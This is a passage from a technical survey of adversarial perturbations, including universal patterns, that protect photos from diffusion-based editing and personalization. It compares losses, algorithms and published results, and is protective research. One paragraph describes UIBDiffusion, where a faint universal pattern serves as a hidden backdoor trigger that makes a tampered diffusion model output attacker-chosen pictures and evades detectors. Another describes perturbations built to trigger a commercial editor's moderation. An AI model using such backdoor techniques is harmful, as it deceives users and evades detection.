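Spreading the attention explains only part of VETO's advantage. Grebe and colleagues replaced the entropy with a loss that lowers attention and left everything else in VETO the same. According to an automated judge, edit success on FLUX.2 rose only from 3.3% to 8.3%. Sending the gradient through the reference photo instead of the canvas raised edit success by 19 points. On FIBO-Edit, changing the loss raised it by 19 points, while changing the gradient path did not raise it.

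The patterns computed on FLUX.2 also worked on four variants of it, including a smaller model, where edit success was at most 6%. These variants are closely related, like VGG-16 and VGG-19 among the classifiers. To protect a photo against both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, the researchers combined the gradients from the two editors. With a budget of 12/255 and 200 updates, this reduced edit success to 1.7% and 7.7%, respectively.

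### Making the editor copy the photo

In *Copying as Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) go further and increase the attention to the photo. Because the weights sum to one, this takes influence away from the prompt and the canvas, which an editor needs to carry out an instruction, whereas lowering the photo's share would give them more influence.

They checked this by setting the attention inside FLUX.1 Kontext by hand. With no attention on the photo, the model still produced pictures that matched the prompt. When all the canvas attention went to the photo in enough of the early layers, the model reproduced the photo instead of editing it, even when the photo was completely black.

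The protection loss is

minimize the average of (1 − m)²

Here m is the share of attention that one canvas token gives to the photo, and the average covers all canvas tokens in the chosen early layers. The square gives priority to tokens with a low share. Raising m from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces the term by 0.15, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces it by 0.03. DeContext's plain average counts both changes equally, so a pattern could score well mainly through the background. In one full-body photo, only 49 of 1,024 patches covered the face.

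The table gives edit success, as judged by a vision-language model, for perturbations capped at 12/255. "Prediction error" is the approach Shen and colleagues tried first.

| Protection | FLUX.1 Kontext: portraits / full-body | FIBO-Edit: portraits / full-body |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% / 81.6% | 80.0% / 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 78.0% / 81.8% | 82.3% / 81.3% |
| Prediction error | 52.0% / 44.2% | 52.7% / 47.6% |
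| DeContext | 21.0% / 24.9% | 59.7% / 66.4% |
| Copying as Defense | 16.0% / 5.1% | 18.3% / 56.4% |

Copying works best in three of the four cases, but raising the prediction error works better on full-body photos in FIBO-Edit. DeContext is only 4 to 7 points weaker on full-body photos than on portraits, so the size of the face seems to matter less than Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest. PhotoGuard has almost no effect here but works well on FLUX.2, so its success evidently depends on the editor.

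The evidence on lowering attention also conflicts. When Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the direction of their loss, edit success on full-body photos was 80.7%, almost the same as without protection. In VETO, a loss that lowers attention still worked well on FLUX.2. The two tests used different editors and gradient paths, and neither paper compares VETO with Copying as Defense, so it is too early to say which direction is better in general.

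These comparisons omit UniDef, the per-image method described at the start. Grebe and colleagues explain that its loss was derived for older denoising models and would need adapting to the newer editors, which use a different training objective called flow matching. In MIRAGE, Nasery and colleagues target the content moderation of commercial editing services instead of the generator. They compute patterns that trigger the moderation, so that the services refuse the request. This could help where the model's weights are secret, but not against a forger who runs an open model without moderation.

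### What a shared pattern has to average over

A universal version of any of these losses has to find one pattern v for many images:

minimize (1/N) · Σᵢ (average over c, t and g of ℓ(xᵢ + v, c, t, g)), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the chosen loss, with its sign reversed if the original method maximizes it. The prompt c, the noise level t and the noise g are unknown in advance, even when the pattern protects only one photo. For a shared pattern, the photo is unknown too. Some losses are easier to use for a shared pattern than others.

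| Loss | Prompts to average over | Part that depends on the image |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | none | none |
| *Glaze* | none | repainted copy of each artwork |
| AdvDM | none in its basic form | none |
| Anti-DreamBooth | training prompts | surrogate fine-tuned on each person |
| Semantic attack | words for the subject | region that contains the subject |
| DeContext | pool of 60 | none |
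| VETO and Copying as Defense | empty prompt only | none on FLUX models |

The encoder attack is the easiest to carry out with one pattern shared across images because it involves no prompt and no diffusion noise. Glaze is harder to adapt this way because each artwork has its own target, so a single pattern would have to move all the artworks in useful directions at once.

The prompt can greatly affect how well a pattern works. Le and colleagues computed patterns for the training word "sks" and then fine-tuned a model with "t@t". The share of pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% to 34%, though the faces that were detected were no more similar to the person. Testing a pattern only with the prompt it was computed for could therefore overstate its strength in use.

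Drawing one random image, prompt and noise level for each update seems to be the way to approximate the average that takes the least computation. Shen and colleagues justify this for DeContext by noting that such a gradient is correct on average. But PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient from one draw can cancel a large one from another. Adding up the gradients from several draws before taking the sign, as in the aggregation method for classifiers, reduces this problem. Lo and colleagues and Grebe and colleagues both average over ten noise levels, and a shared pattern has to work across even more variation.

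Where the loss acts may also matter more for a shared pattern. An attention map determines where each word has an effect, while the output of the cross-attention layer also contains information from the words themselves. When Lee and colleagues computed a universal pattern against diffusion-based editing, a loss on this output protected images better than a loss on the map.

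## Computing one pattern against diffusion-based image editing

Two groups have published methods for computing a single pattern that protects new photos against editing with Stable Diffusion. In *One Noise to Fool Them All* (CVPR workshop, 2025), Singhal, Badgujar and Bhardwaj target the encoder, so their method needs no prompts and never runs the denoiser. Lee and colleagues target the cross-attention layers and try to make the editor treat every photo as a picture of the same subject, such as a tiger. Both groups use Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate and need its weights.

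### Two losses on the encoder

Stable Diffusion's encoder returns a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each value of the code, and the software draws the value from a bell curve with that centre and width. Singhal and colleagues try two losses on these numbers. One is the loss from PhotoGuard's encoder attack, applied here to the means, with a grey image as the target. The other comes from an earlier per-image method called the posterior collapse attack:

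L_zero = Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) / s

Singhal and colleagues test both minimizing and maximizing L_zero. Minimizing it drives the means and standard deviations towards zero, which leaves a code with almost no information about the photo. Maximizing it pushes them to extreme values that were rare in the denoiser's training.

The original posterior collapse attack uses the full Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the code's distribution with a bell curve of variance s around zero:

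½ · Σᵢ ( (σᵢ² + μᵢ²)/s − 1 + ln(s/σᵢ²) )

In this version, s sets the variance that the code should end up with. The shorter loss drops the logarithm, so s only scales the whole loss. That has no effect on sign steps and almost none on Adam, so anyone rebuilding the method can ignore s. The shorter loss is also close to PhotoGuard's, which differs mainly in moving the means towards the code of a grey image instead of towards zero.

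### Image by image, or in batches

The first of the two algorithms resembles the one from 2016, with an added check:

1. Start with v = 0 and shuffle the training images.
2. Take the next image and run eight attack steps from the current v to lower the loss on that image. The result is a candidate pattern.
3. Add the candidate to every training image and compute the total loss. Keep the candidate only if this total is lower than with the current v.
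4. After the last image, shuffle again and make another pass, up to five in all.

Suppose three images each have a loss of 10. A candidate computed for one of them lowers that image's loss to 4 but raises the other two to 14 each. The total rises from 30 to 32, so the algorithm discards the candidate. The 2016 algorithm has no such check, so one of its updates can undo earlier successes.

The check takes a lot of computation. With 128 training images, the five passes include 5,120 attack steps, but testing the 640 candidates on every image takes 81,920 encoder runs.

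The other algorithm adapts mini-batch ascent to the encoder, minimizing or maximizing the loss as required. It starts from random values within the budget and updates the pattern with Adam for 1,000 steps. If every step uses all 128 images, it computes 128,000 gradients, 25 times as many as the image-by-image algorithm.

### Results on four edits

Singhal and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photos at 512×512 pixels, computed their patterns on 128 of them with a budget of 16/255, and tested on the other 872. They asked Stable Diffusion for a watercolour version, sunset lighting and added snow, and also ran it with an empty prompt. The table gives SSIM scores, where lower values mean stronger disruption.

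| Algorithm and loss | Watercolour | Sunset | Snow | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, towards zero | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Batch, towards grey | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Batch, away from zero | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Image by image, towards zero | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Image by image, towards grey | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Batch optimization towards zero is the strongest on three of the four prompts and has the lowest PSNR on all four. Pushing the code away from zero is the weakest for snow and the empty prompt. It is unclear from these results which algorithm is better. The image-by-image version did slightly better on every prompt with the grey target, but the batch version did better on three of the four with the zero target. The runs also used different optimizers, so the algorithm may not explain these small differences.

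The prompt affects the score far more than the method does. The same pattern scores 0.55 on one prompt and 0.21 on another, partly because some edits constrain the output less than others. The comparison doesn't include a score for random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the difference comes from the pattern.

Singhal and colleagues also varied the number of training images for two of the batch versions. Patterns computed from just 16 to 32 images disrupted edits of new photos considerably, and the gains levelled off at around 64 to 128 images. The training set had only 128 images, so this test could not show whether thousands would help.

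### Making the editor see one subject

Lee and colleagues adapt the targeted patterns used against classifiers, but define the target through the cross-attention layers instead of a label. They choose a subject, generate one picture of it with Stable Diffusion, and use two losses.

The injection loss makes the layers respond to a protected photo as they would to the target picture:

L_inj = Σₗ ‖ CAₗ(x + v, c_T) − CAₗ(x_T, c_T) ‖₂²

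CAₗ(x, c) is the output of cross-attention layer l for image x and prompt c. The target picture is x_T and its prompt is c_T, for example "tiger". For a photo of a bus, the loss is low if the denoiser's cross-attention layers, given the prompt "tiger", produce similar outputs for the bus photo and the tiger picture.

The suppression loss makes the layers respond differently to the protected photo and the original when the prompt is the photo's own caption, c:

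L_sup = −Σₗ ‖ CAₗ(x + v, c) − CAₗ(x, c) ‖₂²

The pattern minimizes the average of L_inj + L_sup over the training images. Unlike cross-entropy, the suppression loss doesn't need a cap, because a cross-attention output is a weighted average of vectors that depend only on the prompt, so the amount it can change is bounded.

Training uses 10,000 images with captions from LAION, a large collection of pictures from the web, and a budget of 10/255.

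1. Start with random values within the budget.
2. Add v to a training image and cut any pixel values that fall outside the valid range.
3. At each of five noise levels, add noise to the original, the protected copy and the target picture, and compute the gradient of the two losses. Add up the five gradients.
4. Move every value of v by 1/255 according to the sign of the sum, and cut the result back to the budget.
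5. Continue with the next image. Make 20 passes through the collection.

The choice of noise levels hardly matters. Lower or higher sets gave almost the same protection.

In the published algorithm, each update moves every value in the pattern by a tenth of the budget, so 20 updates in the same direction carry a value from one limit to the other. Each update also depends on a single image, so the last few images probably have too much influence on the final pattern. Averaging the gradients over a batch, or shrinking the step size towards the end, should reduce this influence in a reimplementation, though the paper tests neither.

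### Why the output and not the map

Lee and colleagues prefer the layer's output to the attention map because the output also carries the meaning of the words. But the vectors that carry this meaning come from the prompt, and the pattern cannot change them, so within a layer the pattern can affect the output only by changing the map.

A loss on the output still differs from a loss on the map, because changes to the map that leave the output the same don't affect it. Suppose a prompt has three words whose vectors are the single numbers 1, 1 and 5, with attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The output is 1.8. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the first word to the second leaves the output at 1.8, while moving it to the third raises the output to 2.6. A squared loss on the map is the same for both changes, but a loss on the output is nonzero only for the second.

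### Comparison with older losses

For comparison, Lee and colleagues adapted three per-image losses to train universal perturbations, using the same training images and budget. "Encoder" is PhotoGuard's encoder attack with a black target, and "map" is Semantic Attack's loss on the attention map. "Embedding" comes from AdvPaint, a defence against inpainting, and disturbs the vectors from which the attention layers compute their weights.

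The test used 500 generated images of ten subjects, such as buses, cats and women, with two prompts for each subject. One prompt replaced the subject and the other usually changed its surroundings or added something. The LPIPS and SSIM columns compare edits of protected images with edits of the originals. The last column uses CLIP features to compare each original with its edit, and lower values mean the edit keeps less of the original.

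| Pattern | LPIPS | SSIM | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.744 |
| Encoder | 0.452 | 0.482 | 0.708 |
| Map | 0.465 | 0.468 | 0.704 |
| Embedding | 0.548 | 0.378 | 0.696 |
| Injection only, no real images | 0.557 | 0.378 | 0.685 |
| Injection and suppression | 0.606 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

The full method performs best on every measure. It beats the embedding loss by 0.058 in LPIPS, a clear margin but smaller than its lead over the other two. The differences in the last column are modest. Even without protection, an edit keeps only part of the original, because the software starts from a very noisy code.

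We cannot infer from the encoder result how the workshop patterns would have performed, because Lee and colleagues used a black target, whereas the strongest workshop version drives the code to zero. The two papers also differ in budget, test images and prompts, so their scores are not comparable.

Another test shows where the improvement comes from. It applied each loss to the attention map and to the layer's output, with these LPIPS scores:

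| Loss | On the map | On the output |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression only | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| Injection only | 0.537 | 0.585 |
| Both | 0.550 | 0.606 |

Suppression on the map is the same as the "map" baseline. Adding a target raises its score by 0.085, and moving both losses to the output adds another 0.056. The move barely changes SSIM, which is 0.335 for the map and 0.332 for the output. Having a target therefore seems to matter more than where in the layer the loss acts.

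The pattern's visibility remains a weakness. The protected copies have a PSNR of 29.4 and an LPIPS of 0.355 relative to the originals, while Glaze penalizes any LPIPS above 0.05. Lowering the budget to 8/255 improves these figures only to 31.4 and 0.306. At that budget, the edits still differ by an LPIPS of 0.574, more than any of the three baselines achieves at 10/255.

### Does the editor really see a tiger?

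Editing with an empty prompt gives the most direct evidence, because the output should then reflect what the editor extracts from the image. In the published examples, the full method's patterns produce content resembling the target, while the per-image methods and the other universal patterns mostly produce distortions. The evidence is only example pictures, with no count of how often the target's content appears.

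The choice of target points in a different direction. Lee and colleagues computed patterns for five targets:

| Target | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Ronaldo (the footballer) | 0.576 |
| Peacock | 0.598 |
| Tiger | 0.606 |
| Sunflower | 0.610 |
| Mandala | 0.621 |

The mandala, an abstract ornament, was the most effective target, yet the edited images show no mandalas. A pattern can evidently spoil an edit without making the target appear, so disrupting the original may matter more than adding the new subject. This makes little difference for protection, but it weakens the explanation that the method works by replacing one subject with another.

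The method can fail when a photo already resembles the target. In the published examples, the tiger pattern did not protect a picture of a bear. Lee and colleagues recommend switching to another target in such cases. Someone with a mixed collection should check the pattern on the pictures most similar to its target.

### Training without real images

The data-free version replaces the LAION images with jigsaw images like those used for classifiers. These are randomly generated patchworks with blurred edges between the pieces, and they become more complex as training proceeds. This version uses only the injection loss, because a jigsaw image has no subject to suppress. It still needs one target picture, which Stable Diffusion can generate.

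The data-free version reaches an LPIPS of 0.557, slightly above the best baseline, which used 10,000 real images. Using real images with the injection loss alone raises the score to 0.585, and adding suppression raises it to 0.606. The data-free version is a reasonable choice for someone without suitable photos, although public photos are easy to find and the full method does not need the photos it will later protect.

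The training images need not show the same subjects as the protected ones. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed from ImageNet 136 classes related to the ten test subjects and trained a pattern on the rest with the suppression loss alone. This pattern scored 0.485, compared with 0.490 for one trained with the suppression loss on LAION images.

More training images improved the full method's score, from 0.517 with 10 images to 0.564 with 100, 0.575 with 1,000 and 0.606 with 10,000. This seems to differ from the early levelling-off that Singhal and colleagues found, but part of the improvement may come from the larger number of updates. If each run made 20 passes with one update per image, the pattern from 10 images received 200 updates and the pattern from 10,000 received 200,000. A fairer test would give every training set the same number of updates.

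### Transfer within the Stable Diffusion family

Lee and colleagues also tested the patterns on three other models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 edit a noisy code of the photo, as version 1.5 does. InstructPix2Pix follows instructions such as "add fireworks to the sky" and receives the photo's code as an extra input. These are the LPIPS scores:

| Pattern | SD 1.5 (surrogate) | SD 1.4 | SD 2.0 | InstructPix2Pix |
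|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.452 | 0.348 | 0.510 | 0.372 |
| Map | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.556 | 0.442 |
| Embedding | 0.548 | 0.492 | 0.579 | 0.419 |
| Injection only, no real images | 0.557 | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.464 |
| Injection and suppression | 0.606 | 0.605 | 0.660 | 0.527 |

The full method does best on all three. Even without protection, edits by version 2.0 keep less of the original than those by version 1.5, with a similarity of 0.694 compared with 0.744, so two edits of the same photo probably differ more. The higher scores on version 2.0 therefore do not mean that the patterns protect better there.

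These models are closely related to the surrogate. *DUAW* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that versions 1.4 and 1.5 use the same encoder and decoder, and that the common variants of this encoder-decoder pair work with any of the Stable Diffusion versions tested in that paper. InstructPix2Pix, the model that *EditShield* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) aims to disrupt, is based on version 1.5. Lee and colleagues call their tests black-box, but *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for protections built only on surrogates and uses "grey-box" when the surrogate and the target share components. By that definition, at least the test on version 1.4 is grey-box.

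The encoder pattern's drop from 0.452 on version 1.4 to 0.348 on version 1.5 is also suspicious, because the two versions share an encoder and so give a protected photo the same code. In two other tests by the same group, the pattern scored almost the same on both versions. The data-free version's scores vary too, and another of the paper's tables gives 0.509 instead of 0.565 on version 1.4. Differences of a few hundredths between methods are therefore not reliable.

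The full method also beat the three baselines on all four models when tested on ImageNet-Edit, a set of real photos with editing prompts, with scores between 0.541 and 0.646. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 make the prompts longer and more detailed, the score on version 1.5 fell from 0.606 to 0.548, and the lead over the embedding loss shrank from 0.058 to 0.037.

### Transformer-based editors

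The denoiser in the older Stable Diffusion models is a U-Net, a convolutional network with attention layers. Lee and colleagues used the same pattern from version 1.5 in two tests on models whose denoiser is a transformer.

On Stable Diffusion 3, the full method still had the highest LPIPS, at 0.467, compared with 0.448 for the map loss, 0.428 for the embedding loss and 0.405 for the encoder loss. Its lead was smaller than before, and all the patterns became weaker as measured by PSNR. The edits no longer clearly showed the target, so any remaining protection probably does not depend on the new subject.

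The other test used FLUX 1.0 for inpainting. The pattern's LPIPS was 0.489, about the same as on Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model, but PSNR rose from 17.5 to 20.6, so the filled-in pictures stayed closer to the unprotected result. The pattern sometimes failed when the region to be filled in was very large or very small.

Neither test covers newer editors that take the photo as a reference, such as FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2, so neither shows whether a shared pattern can disrupt them. Singhal and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

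Results for commercial editors are discouraging, though they concern per-image protections rather than a shared pattern. Nasery and colleagues computed several such protections on a small FLUX.2 model, with a budget of 16/255, and submitted the protected photos to the editing services of OpenAI, Google and xAI. The protections disrupted the local model but had almost no effect on the services. There is little reason to expect a shared pattern computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to do better, since that much older model would have even less in common with the services.

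### Who was first

Lee and colleagues describe their method as the first universal protection against diffusion-based editing and, more broadly, as the first to protect images with a single general-purpose pattern. The 2025 workshop paper by Singhal and colleagues contradicts both claims. They had already computed one pattern on a set of training photos, added it to new photos and measured the effect on edits by Stable Diffusion. Lee and colleagues can still claim the first such pattern with a chosen subject as its target, and much broader testing.

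The broader claim also leaves out DUAW, a 2023 universal watermark against personalization. Ye and colleagues computed it on 100 synthetic pictures, with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. The watermark minimizes the structural similarity between the original picture and the watermarked picture after it passes through the encoder and decoder. Personalization normally leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged, and the fine-tuned models tended to reproduce and amplify small regular patterns in their training pictures.

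A classifier recognized 86% to nearly 100% of the pictures from models trained on watermarked images. This "success rate" means that the watermark leaves a detectable trace, but a detectable picture may still be a good imitation. Ye and colleagues also enlarged the watermark for SDXL, a model whose encoder was trained separately, and report visible distortions but show only examples.

Universal patterns can also help an attacker tamper with a diffusion model. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses one as a hidden trigger. The manipulated model works normally until its starting noise contains the trigger, and then it produces a picture the attacker chose. The trigger is faint, unlike earlier ones such as a grey box or a pair of glasses, and it got past two leading detection methods.

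## One pattern, a few patterns or one per image: choosing between them

Published tests have given conflicting results on whether one shared pattern can protect images as well as a separate pattern for each. Singhal and colleagues found shared patterns stronger, and Lee and colleagues found that theirs mostly matched or beat per-image patterns. But Ahn, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models*, found a shared pattern clearly weaker and developed a compromise called FastProtect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

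### Where the shared pattern lost

Ahn and colleagues tested protection against personalization with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the generator's weights fixed. They measured the FID between generated and real pictures, where a higher value means better protection. Per-image patterns protected better, with an FID of 227.6 compared with 207.6 for a shared pattern. The patterns were almost equally visible, at 0.221 and 0.222 on DISTS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

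The comparison has no FID for unprotected images, so the 20 points could be a small part of the protection or most of it. The per-image figures are identical to the paper's results for PhotoGuard on cartoons with a budget of 8/255, so this test probably covered only cartoons.

### Where it won

Singhal and colleagues compared the two approaches on edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the SSIM scores for patterns that push the photo's code towards zero, with a budget of 16/255 in both columns. Lower scores mean stronger protection.

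| Edit | Per-image, 40 steps | Shared, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Watercolour | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Sunset | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Snow | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Empty prompt | 0.32 | 0.21 |

This cannot be a real limit of per-image patterns. A per-image search is free to choose the shared pattern v, so with the same loss L and the same budget, the best per-image pattern η is always at least as good:

min over η of L(x + η) ≤ L(x + v)

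If the shared pattern does better than per-image patterns, either the per-image search stopped before finding the best pattern, or a lower loss does not reliably mean a worse edit. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training on many images steers the search away from narrow solutions and towards weaknesses that all images share. That may be true, but their per-image search may also have been too short, at only 40 steps. The shared run used 128,000 gradients, nearly four times as many as the per-image attack used for all 872 test photos.

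A fairer test would give each photo more steps or start the search from the shared pattern. Ahn and colleagues tried something similar for personalization, using FastProtect's output as the starting point for PhotoGuard. PhotoGuard alone needed 100 steps to match the protection of that output. When it started from the output, it levelled off at clearly stronger protection after 25 steps. Short per-image runs from scratch therefore understate how much protection per-image patterns can give.

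Lee and colleagues gave the per-image methods 100 steps and a larger budget, 16/255 instead of 10/255. In the table, a higher LPIPS and a lower similarity to the original mean stronger protection. Higher values in the last column mean fainter patterns.

| Protection | LPIPS | Similarity to original | PSNR of protected photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.744 | – |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.584 | 0.677 | 28.7 |
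| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.552 | 0.662 | 27.8 |
| Semantic attack | 0.490 | 0.705 | 30.8 |
| Shared pattern | 0.606 | 0.673 | 29.4 |

The shared pattern changes the edit most, but PhotoGuard's diffusion attack leaves less of the original photo in it, which may matter more to an owner who wants to keep a recognizable person out of the edit. On the real photos of ImageNet-Edit, the shared pattern and the encoder attack were nearly equal on LPIPS, at 0.609 and 0.605. The encoder attack did better on similarity, where lower is better, at 0.652 against 0.661.

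The difference in budgets also matters less than it seems, because the per-image methods use a smaller share of theirs. The typical change per pixel value, calculated from PSNR, is about 8.6 for the shared pattern, 9.4 for the encoder attack, 10.4 for the diffusion attack and 7.3 for the semantic attack. When Lee and colleagues raised the shared pattern's budget to 16/255, its similarity score fell to 0.658, slightly better than the diffusion attack's. But the typical change rose to about 13.9, which made the pattern much easier to see.

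Twenty people also judged 20 pictures. The shared pattern averaged 3.86 out of 5 for disrupting edits, while the three per-image methods scored between 2.23 and 2.49. Participants marked the shared pattern as conspicuous in 38% of votes, compared with 44% for the diffusion attack and 27% for the semantic attack.

Per-image methods designed for a particular kind of editing outperformed the shared pattern on the models they were made for. AdvPaint reached an LPIPS of 0.556 on Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model, compared with 0.488 for the shared pattern, and EditShield reached 0.588 on InstructPix2Pix, compared with 0.568. Their results on other models were mixed. AdvPaint still scored higher than the shared pattern on Stable Diffusion 2.0's inpainting model (0.553 to 0.498) but lower on FLUX (0.447 to 0.489). EditShield scored lower on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.510 to 0.604).

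### Does personalization explain the difference?

In a fourth test, reported in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) also found that a shared pattern was much weaker against personalization. The budgets in the table are out of 255.

| Test | Misuse | Budget, shared / per-image | Main measure | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | personalization | 8 / 8 | FID | per-image |
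| Singhal and colleagues | editing | 16 / 16 | SSIM | shared |
| Lee and colleagues | editing | 10 / 16 | LPIPS | shared |
| Park and colleagues | personalization | 12 / 12 | likeness of faces and styles | per-image |

The results divide neatly by type of misuse. A shared pattern may well be less effective against personalization, because the generator trains on several photos with the same pattern and can adapt to it, as the retrained face editors did. But personalized models also tend to amplify small regular patterns, which should help a shared pattern, and Ye and colleagues designed their shared watermark around this tendency. The four tests also differ in their losses and in the thoroughness of their search for per-image patterns, so they cannot show that the type of misuse causes the difference in results.

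### A few patterns, chosen by the image's code

FastProtect keeps several ready-made patterns and picks one for each photo. Ahn and colleagues trained it on 80,000 images of objects, faces, paintings and cartoons. K-means clustering first sorts the images into four groups, so that images in the same group have similar codes. Training then produces one pattern for all images and an extra pattern for each group. Each pattern moves an image's code towards that of a target image.

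Sorting images into groups helps because images with different codes need different changes to reach the same target. Suppose each code is a single number and a pattern shifts it by a fixed amount. Four photos have codes of 1, 2, 8 and 9, and the target is 5. The codes already average 5, so no single shift applied to all four can reduce their total squared distance from the target, which is 50. With two groups, shifting the low codes by +3.5 and the high ones by −3.5 reduces the total to 1. Real encoders are more complex, but the same conflict arises.

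A new photo goes through five steps:

1. Run the encoder on a copy of the photo at 512×512 pixels.
2. Choose one of three target images, whose designs repeat rarely, moderately or often. The software picks the target whose code is closest to the photo's in entropy, a measure of how varied the values are.
3. Find the group whose codes are most like the photo's.
4. Add the general pattern and the group's pattern for that target. Each may use half the budget.
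5. Weaken the result in areas where LPIPS shows that people would notice it most.

With three targets, FastProtect stores 15 patterns in all. The next table shows how the protection grows as Ahn and colleagues add each part.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, one pattern per image | 227.6 |
| One shared pattern | 207.6 |
| Four extra patterns, averaged | 214.5 |
| Four extra patterns, chosen by code | 225.9 |
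| With a loss on the encoder's inner layers | 234.6 |
| With a choice of target | 238.8 |

Choosing each image's pattern by its code recovers 18 of the 20 points lost by sharing patterns between images. A per-image method could also use the last two additions, which improve the loss and the target, so FastProtect's lead over PhotoGuard is not evidence against per-image patterns.

The table also leaves out the weakening in step 5. When that step is included and the budgets are equal at 8/255, PhotoGuard has the higher FID on all four kinds of image, while FastProtect's patterns are fainter. When Ahn and colleagues adjusted the budgets so that the methods protected about equally well, FastProtect's patterns were less visible on objects, faces and cartoons, but not on paintings.

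FastProtect's advantage may not carry over to editing. In the test by Lee and colleagues, it had an LPIPS of 0.451, practically the same as the 0.452 of a single pattern computed with the encoder loss, though FastProtect's perturbation was somewhat fainter.

### One pattern per person

Another compromise is to share one pattern among photos of the same person. Teng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Cloak*, report that a pattern made for one photo protects other photos of the same person noticeably less well. Their method therefore computes a pattern meant to protect any photo of that person, including future ones.

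The software fine-tunes a generator on a few photos so that a rare word stands for the person. It then finds the text vector that best describes each photo and fits a bell curve to these vectors. Vectors drawn from the curve should describe the person in other poses, lighting and surroundings. For each update to the pattern, the software draws one of these vectors and has the generator produce a partly noised picture from it. It then adjusts the pattern so that adding it to the picture changes the denoiser's prediction as much as possible.

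Each person needs their own fine-tuning run and pattern. After that, protecting a new photo only requires adding the pattern to it, as with a fully shared pattern.

### A network that makes the pattern in one pass

RID, the Real-time Identity Defender, gives every photo its own pattern without a separate search for each one. In *Protecting your portraits*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 70,000 face photos to output perturbations that raise the denoiser's error. The training also reduces visible grid marks by keeping the output close to patterns from Anti-DreamBooth. Training the network only to imitate those patterns did not protect the faces well.

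Guo and colleagues tested RID on photos of 15 people from a different collection. Even with small budgets, the similarity between the generated faces and the real person fell from 0.59 to about 0.4. RID scored slightly below AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth, but the researchers consider its protection comparable because the generated faces look similarly distorted.

Park and colleagues confirm the order. Their score is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by the similarity of those faces to the person, so a lower score means better protection. It was 0.443 without protection, 0.362 with RID, 0.345 with AdvDM and 0.311 with Anti-DreamBooth.

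DiffVax, by Ozden and colleagues, applies the same idea to editing. It is fast but needs a mask that marks part of the photo. In inpainting tests by Lee and colleagues, the shared pattern had a higher LPIPS than DiffVax on all three models, even though it was trained without masks or inpainting. PSNR gave a different result on two of the models. On FLUX, for example, the filled-in pictures differed more from the normal result with DiffVax (18.4 decibels) than with the shared pattern (20.6 decibels).

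### Generating the pattern step by step

Park and colleagues argue that a single pass is too little to reproduce what a long search finds. Their protective diffusion model, or PDM, starts from noise and refines a pattern for the given photo over 50 steps. It is a small diffusion model that generates perturbations instead of pictures. Its training has three stages:

1. Compute patterns for 5,000 faces and 5,000 artworks with PGD, using between 50 and 250 steps per image.
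2. Train the model to generate similar patterns when given the photo.
3. Train it further on the protection loss itself, with random compression, resizing or noise applied to the protected photos.

The table compares ways of producing the pattern, all using the same loss and a budget of 12/255. The style column measures how closely generated artworks resemble the artist's own. Lower is better in both columns.

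| Source of the pattern | Face score | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.41 | 0.414 |
| One shared pattern | about 0.19 | 0.356 |
| Network, one pass | about 0.09 | 0.228 |
| PDM, 50 steps | 0.07 | 0.145 |
| Per-image search, 100 steps | 0.07 | 0.157 |

PDM essentially matched the per-image search it learned from, and took 1.04 seconds per photo instead of 10.4. Some of its strength comes from a more visible pattern, but a weakened version was less visible than PhotoGuard's patterns and still did much better, with a face score of 0.084 compared with 0.151.

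The shared pattern is the weakest in the table, yet it more than halves the face score. In the same tests, Anti-DreamBooth made a new pattern for every photo and scored 0.308 on faces. This suggests that a good loss function can matter more than giving every photo its own pattern.

### A shared error instead of shared pixels

The loss in these tests comes from a theory about what a generator learns from protected photos. For each photo, the residual r is the noise the denoiser predicts minus the noise the software added. The gradient that fine-tuning uses to change the weights is

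2 · Jᵀr

J is a table of slopes that describes how the prediction changes with the weights. It depends on which weights the forger chooses to train. Park and colleagues target r instead, because it is the same for every choice at the start of training.

Fine-tuning trains the generator to correct its errors on the protected photos, and the generator then applies the same correction to new pictures. If the errors point in different directions, the corrections largely cancel out. For example, errors of (5, 0) and (−5, 0) on two photos average to zero. Errors of (3, 1) and (3, −1) are smaller, but they average to (3, 0), and this consistent bias spoils the generated pictures.

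To create such a bias, the method pushes every photo's residual in the direction of rₜ, the average residual of a fixed target image:

maximize ⟨r, rₜ⟩ / ‖rₜ‖₂

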